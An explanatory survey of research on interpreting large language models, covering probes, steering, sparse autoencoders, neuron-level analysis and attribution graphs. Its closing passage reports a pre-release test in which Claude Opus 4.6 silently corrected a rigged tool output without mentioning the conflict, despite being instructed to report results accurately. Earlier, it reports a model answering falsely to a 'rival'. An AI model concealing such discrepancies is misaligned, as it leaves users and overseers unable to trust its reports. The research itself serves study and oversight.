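# Research directions for making large language models transparent and understandable

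## Why a language model is hard to understand, and what would count as an explanation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are built on these models. Their developers can describe the training procedure exactly and measure how well a model performs, but they cannot explain in any detail why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out. Its methods range from analyzing the numbers inside the network to asking the model to explain its answer, and some are much more trustworthy than others.

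If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, it does so because a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to contrast ordinary software with generative AI, whose behaviour nobody wrote. He repeats a remark by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

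### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes the prompt "36+59=", a separate routine splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. This prompt might become four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers learned in training. A mid-sized model might use 4,096 numbers per token.

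The four lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. At the = sign it is the only way in for the fact that 36 and 59 came earlier. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token as a plain sum:

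state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the adding matters for interpretability because it makes the final state a sum of contributions from every earlier component, so researchers can ask what each one contributed.

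After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at the = sign by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked out the answer correctly, 95 gets the highest probability. The model outputs 95, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers it multiplies by, can print out every activation, but the activations are unlabelled numbers. A researcher learns almost nothing by reading them one by one, because networks represent more concepts than they have individual units and spread each concept over many units. Researchers call this superposition.

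### Why training leaves no program behind

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and, for each token, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or a program that checks whether the model's code runs.

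In all three stages, the network is graded only on its output. A network that adds by carrying the one gets the same grade as a network that uses an unfamiliar method, as long as both print 95. So training puts no pressure on the network to use a method that people can read, and nobody writes the method down. In their survey, Rai and colleagues compare the researcher's task to that of a programmer who works backwards from a compiled program to its source code. If anything, the researcher's task is harder, because a compiled program once had source code and a designer who could have explained it, while the network's method never had either.

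### Four questions in one

Somebody who wants an explanation of the answer 95 could be after any of four things.

Researchers may want to know what the model represents, such as whether anything in the activation at the = sign stands for "the sum ends in 5". A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a unit found by some tool, that stands for one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers use sparse autoencoders to split activations into parts, the Jacobian lens to list the words an activation makes more likely, or natural language autoencoders to translate an activation into sentences.

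Even a complete list of features would not show how the model computes the answer, because it would leave out which features caused which others as the model added 36 and 59 to get 95. Research on circuits and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of those causes, tries to find these links.

A model's own output is another possible source of explanation. Researchers can ask it how it did a sum, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. Some train models to report on themselves more accurately, and others test whether the written reasoning matches what drove the answer.

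The last question is which training data made the model the way it is. Training data attribution estimates this using influence functions and other methods. A less ambitious approach searches the training text for documents that match an answer. Other research tries to make the first two questions easier to answer by building models with readable parts from the start.

People often confuse these questions, which is harmful because a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another. The most common mistake is to assume that a model's description of its method matches the method it used.

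### A tidy reason that is false

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated roughly how large the sum was and another that worked out the last digit exactly, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens.

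The steps of that arithmetic are all correct, but as far as the tracing method can show, they don't describe what the network did. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the rest could in principle include a carrying step. Other evidence also suggests that language models don't add the way people are taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as a kind of helix. The researchers propose that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers.

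Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such a guide. If it learned the two skills separately, its explanation of a sum could differ from the method it used without Claude lying.

The standard terms for this come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is highly plausible and, on the evidence, unfaithful. Conversely, a model may get an answer wrong and faithfully describe the bad reasoning behind it. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a high-stakes setting. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will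 reoffend and believes that the attached explanation shows how the system reached that prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation reflects how a model decided, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not solve this problem. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool, because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model decided. Some experimental evidence supports the concern about human judgment. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's explanation of itself persuasive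 even though its answer was incorrect.

So researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This can be measured, but an unfaithful explanation can also pass the test. An observer who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict 95 for 36+59 and 96 for 37+59, even though Claude does not add that way. Only the model's mistakes would show that the explanation is wrong. Other indirect tests rest on other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary between tasks and between models.

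Perfect faithfulness is probably unrealistic. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so on some input it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Researchers throughout the field use three basic checks, and the difference between the first and the other two is the most important point of method.

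A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To test for "the sum ends in 5", a researcher would record the activation at the = sign for several thousand sums, label each with the sum's last digit, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it does well, the activations contain the last digit in a form the probe can read. Researchers keep probes simple, usually a single weighted sum, because a more complex probe might do the addition itself from activations that contain only 36 and 59.

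Researchers can also find a direction without a classifier. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activity typical of each emotion. Anthropic reports that in a first check on a large set of other documents, each pattern was strongest on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

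Evidence of this sort is correlational. Just as umbrellas are a sign of rain but do not cause it, a model's activations may contain information that does not affect what the model writes next.

To find out whether a piece of internal activity affects a model's output, researchers have to change it. Ablation removes the activity, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and then lets the rest of the computation run. Steering adds activity, typically a multiple of a direction. Anthropic did both with a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Without intervention, Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the part of its internal state that stood for "rabbit", just before that line began, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" at the same point, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't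 rhyme. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the change in the output has to come from the altered activity, allowing for some randomness in how models pick tokens. A probe reads activity without changing it, so it can't show that the activity affects the output.

The two kinds of evidence can differ greatly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a linear readout that recovered the truth from a model's activations with a perfect score of 1.000, in a setting where the model answered falsely to a "rival". The paper also tested adding the readout's direction to the residual stream at four small doses. In one model trained by reward, 1,000 rival trials at each dose produced no truthful answers, so the perfect readout score did not predict the result of the intervention. The model may still use the direction, since the largest dose was at most 8.6% of the typical size of the residual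 stream and a larger dose might have more effect.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about probes. Three directions out of 4,096 appeared to carry the information used by a classifier of medical errors, because removing them cut its accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But on data not used to choose the three directions, removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and steering with them did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

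Interventions also have limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and successful steering shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Steering does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, because the added direction may mix several concepts or trigger a computation that the model never performs on its own. Ablation can miss a real mechanism, since removing one pathway may change nothing if a second does the same job. It is therefore best to have a readout and an intervention that agree, a combination that *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls strictly stronger than either alone.

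### How much a tool captures, and when to call a result demonstrated

Many tools replace an activation with something simpler, such as a handful of features or a paragraph of text, and then rebuild the activation from it. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, measures how much survives the trip:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ variance of the real activations)

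The variance here is the error from always guessing the average activation. A tool that does no better than this has an FVE of 0, a tool whose error is 0.3 of the variance has an FVE of 0.7, and a tool that reconstructs activations perfectly has an FVE of 1. For scale, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned activations into text and back with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

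The unexplained 0.3 may include whatever determined the answer. A high FVE also doesn't make the text in the middle true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves note that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

Loose wording makes all this worse. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and its results depend heavily on how one interprets verbs like "encodes". The researchers blame unsettled terminology more than bad findings. "Demonstrated" should mean that someone measured the result and either compared it with a baseline, such as a random direction or a simpler method, or supported it with a causal test.

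They should also name the size of the model, or at least the model itself if the developer keeps the size private, as Anthropic does for Claude. Many of the field's best-known findings come from toy networks or small models, and Rai and colleagues stress that researchers have to check whether the same features and circuits appear in large ones.

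## Splitting internal activity into separate concepts

Each feed-forward part of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, then adds its own fixed pattern back into the stream, scaled by that number. In early work on image networks, many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This suggested that researchers could not understand a model just by labelling its neurons one at a time, as they could if each neuron stood for one concept.

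Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as a sum, which in slightly different symbols is:

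x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is an activation of n numbers, each v is the direction of one concept, each a is how strongly that concept is present, and m is much larger than n. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap causes little interference as long as almost all the a's are zero on any given token. That seems plausible for text, since a passage about Hebrew grammar is rarely also about DNA.

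Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, a network stores no more concepts than it has neurons, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with single neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several concepts without any superposition.

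### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, then to read an activation researchers need to recover the directions and how strongly each is present. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that they train to do this, using activations recorded from the model under study. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which share one training loss:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

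decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss: the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_d from the activation, and each row of the matrix W_e measures how far the result points in one direction. The encoder then adds another offset, b_e, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, has one number for each dictionary entry, and most of these numbers are zero if training has gone well. The decoder multiplies each number by that entry's direction, a column of W_d, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction x̂.

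The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers also fix the length of the columns of W_d. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to match, without using fewer features.

A toy case shows what an encoder like this can and can't do. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart:

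d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose both offsets are zero and the encoder and decoder use the same three directions. For the activation 2d₁, which is (2, 0), the encoder's readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the decoder correctly returns 2d₁. For the activation d₁ + d₂, which is (½, √3/2), the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂, which is half the correct size.

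The cause is interference between d₁ and d₂, which point partly away from each other, so the presence of either lowers the reading for the other by ½. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the reconstruction of this activation, but then 2d₁ would be reconstructed as 4d₁. When only one concept is present, ReLU removes the interference completely, which is why the approach depends so heavily on sparsity.

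Real dictionaries are much bigger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, where each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, which took about twelve hours on a single graphics chip. Gemma's weights stayed fixed during training. Many newer designs replace the penalty with a stricter rule. TopK, for example, keeps a set number of the largest entries in f and sets the rest to zero.

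The features come without names. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. Doing this by hand for 73,728 features is impractical, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes the label. A second model then tests the label by using it to predict which new passages activate the feature, and inaccurate predictions indicate a bad label.

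Labels produced this way are often vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes this to forcing a single description onto a unit that responds to several unrelated patterns, and to writing the description in a single pass without checking it against the unit's recorded activity. It proposes a team of AI agents that separate the patterns and revise each description until it matches that activity.

Even a good label of this kind describes only what activates a feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers steer with it by adding a multiple of its column of W_d to the residual stream while the model runs.

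### What the dictionaries found and what they missed

In 2023, Anthropic split the activity of 512 neurons in a small one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded human rater found the features far more interpretable than the neurons. The next year, the company extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

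Researchers soon found that the dictionaries left a lot out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He suspected that few outsiders knew this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which makes it look small. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's SAE work on GPT-4, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind basically agreed, though Nanda warned that converting such losses into computing power is difficult.

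In March 2025, Nanda's team published discouraging results from using SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe trained on the activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts not in its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts. The team cut back its SAE research.

A failure like this could mean that the SAE found the wrong features, or that it found the right ones but they were not useful for the task. It is hard to tell which with a real model, because nobody knows its true features. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then checked how closely the dictionary entries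 lined up with the true directions.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK matched only 3. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. The most common could appear in one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs reached an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

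The dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct most of an activation from features that don't match the model's concepts. One reason is that some concepts are rare. Missing a concept that appears once in 300,000 activations barely raises the average error, so training does little to make the SAE learn it.

The loss can also be lower for a wrong description than for the right one. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, suppose that the first two concepts often occur together. The true description of d₁ + d₂ uses two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A spare dictionary entry pointing along the sum could describe the same activation just as accurately with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The SAE would have a lower loss on that activation if it used a feature for the combination, even though the model stores two separate concepts.

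Other ways of grading a dictionary turn out to be weak as well. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while holding key parts at random values, or close to them. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned meaningful features, these hobbled versions should have done badly. They almost matched the fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
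|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the restricted versions is not fully random, because it lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of that size can bring a direction much closer to a meaningful one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, only that good scores on these four tests don't guarantee a good dictionary.

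In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem goes well beyond SAEs. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict social emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues point to similar artefacts in AI. SAEs, probes and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks that still had random weights and so had learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against a definite alternative and to say how uncertain it is.

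There are some good arguments for still using SAEs. An SAE can find a concept that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe finds only what a researcher has already thought of and collected examples for. In the 2024 exchange with Bushnaq, Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors, though he added that nobody knew how to evaluate them. The success of TopK on equally common features also suggests that some of the failures come from particular SAE designs, and that a better design might avoid them.

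Another reply is that some concepts don't have the geometry that SAEs assume. The SAE equations treat a concept as a straight line, where moving further in the same direction means more of the concept. Some concepts have other shapes, like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. A single dictionary entry can't represent a curve, but many entries can cover it together, each active along a short stretch, as flat tiles can cover a dome. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that this tiling explains many common problems with SAEs. The individual entries seem arbitrary when viewed one by one, and two SAEs trained from different random starts may divide the same curve in different places.

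If they are right, the dictionaries capture something real, but researchers should study groups of features together. This gives up much of the original promise that each feature would be one of the model's own units. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath describe their shift from SAEs to geometric structure in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

### The dispute over readable neurons

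In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had turned to dictionaries because of a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire and earlier helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI. He presents the essay of nearly 26,000 words as a working hypothesis, but it still drew a lot of attention. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it.

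Cammarata starts with the old evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. In another classic example, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw another circuit like it.

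Both examples come from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, neurons became less specific, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts as superposition predicts. This is his most direct evidence against superposition, but it comes from image models, which are far smaller than today's language models and perform a much narrower task.

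For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in current models can output negative as well as positive numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

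He credits both better models and better tools. One neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it only used earlier text. Other neurons come to respond to more things as training goes on. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

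A rater who saw only the final list of passages might well call that neuron polysemantic. Cammarata counts such added triggers as extensions of a single original function, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one treats as a single thing and how many weak activations one includes. Someone monitoring a model needs to know which trigger activated a neuron on a particular token, which is different from knowing how the neuron came to have several triggers.

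Readable neurons are of little use if nobody has time to read them, so Cammarata proposes having AI agents run the experiments at a scale no human team could manage. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tried this in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

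The agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is seldom about a neuron's topic, so even a vague description might pass this test. A harder test simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. These simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

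Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter at any one moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss at that same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. In Goodfire's test model, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

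Two other responses suggest that the disagreement is partly about where to look. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, all writing to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. SAEs often work on the residual stream, as in the Gemma experiments, so they could still be useful even if neurons were readable.

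Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier researchers looked too much at what activates a neuron and too little at what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for questions about both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the program is John the Ripper. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

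Some of the evidence that neurons are a workable unit came from outside Goodfire, before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits.

The more serious doubt is whether readable neurons are enough to explain complicated behaviour. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata himself says that it is not a full solution and that it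 is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Even a perfect label for each of the 286,000 Gemma neurons would leave a reader with 286,000 labels for one token and no account of how the neurons worked together. Facts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly stand for related concepts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that results like Goodfire's depend on the prompts tested, while much of the point of interpretability is to predict what models will do in situations nobody has tested.

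Neurons have performed better in practical tests than sceptics might expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their labels and their effects on the output, with no further training. Steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had done worse than a simple probe in Google DeepMind's tests.

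## Tracing the steps from prompt to answer

To learn how a model produces an answer, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on finding the circuits behind a single answer. The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

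### Building the graph

SAE features are hard to build circuits from. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that such a feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing the feature's effect through a feed-forward layer requires accounting for all of them. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

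Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. In slightly simplified symbols:

features at layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

imitated output at layer n: ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ a₁ + D₂→ₙ a₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ aₙ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against sparsity, but the target is the real feed-forward output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

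Replacing the feed-forward parts with the transcoder produces what the researchers call a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the original model's feed-forward output and the copy's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, because nobody knows what produced them. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns by recording how strongly each token drew on each earlier token in the original model and treating those numbers as fixed. They do the same with the scaling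 factors that keep activations at a steady size.

After these repairs, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, and the path from one feature to the next involves only multiplying and adding. Each arrow then has a simple value:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The arrow from Dallas to Texas then has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the only other arrows into the Texas feature have values of 1 and −0.5, its total input is 2.5, and it becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

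Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes them. It estimates how much each node influences the output along every path, then removes the nodes and arrows that matter least. This usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

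### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence it saw in training.

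The graph contains both kinds of path. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of Texas-related features. Features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that specific word. A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas.

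The researchers named the group "Texas." Its features represent narrower things, such as the state's law and government, and on this prompt they share only a connection to Texas.

These findings describe the repaired copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal values. The results fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

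The best test was to swap the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group. The prompt still said Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

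| Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The later part of the computation finds the capital of whatever place the middle features represent, even an empire that no longer exists. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers, though it may still contribute to the normal answer. The three places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention, which the researchers take as a sign that those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

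### How often this works

Lindsey and colleagues say they chose the Dallas example because their method succeeded on it. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes are one measure of what a graph leaves out. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest began at error nodes. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not find out what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

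Freezing attention causes a different problem. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not why the model had attended to option B, which is what the graph needed to explain. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature staying off. For example, Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress its features for being unable to answer.

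Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic put the human effort at a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. That figure excludes training the transcoder, which researchers do once per model.

Other groups can now do this work too. In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for tracing circuits in open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since presented replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

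### A tool that returned the wrong answer

By 2026, Anthropic was using attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour in a model before its release. In tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately and told that users could not see the tool's output.

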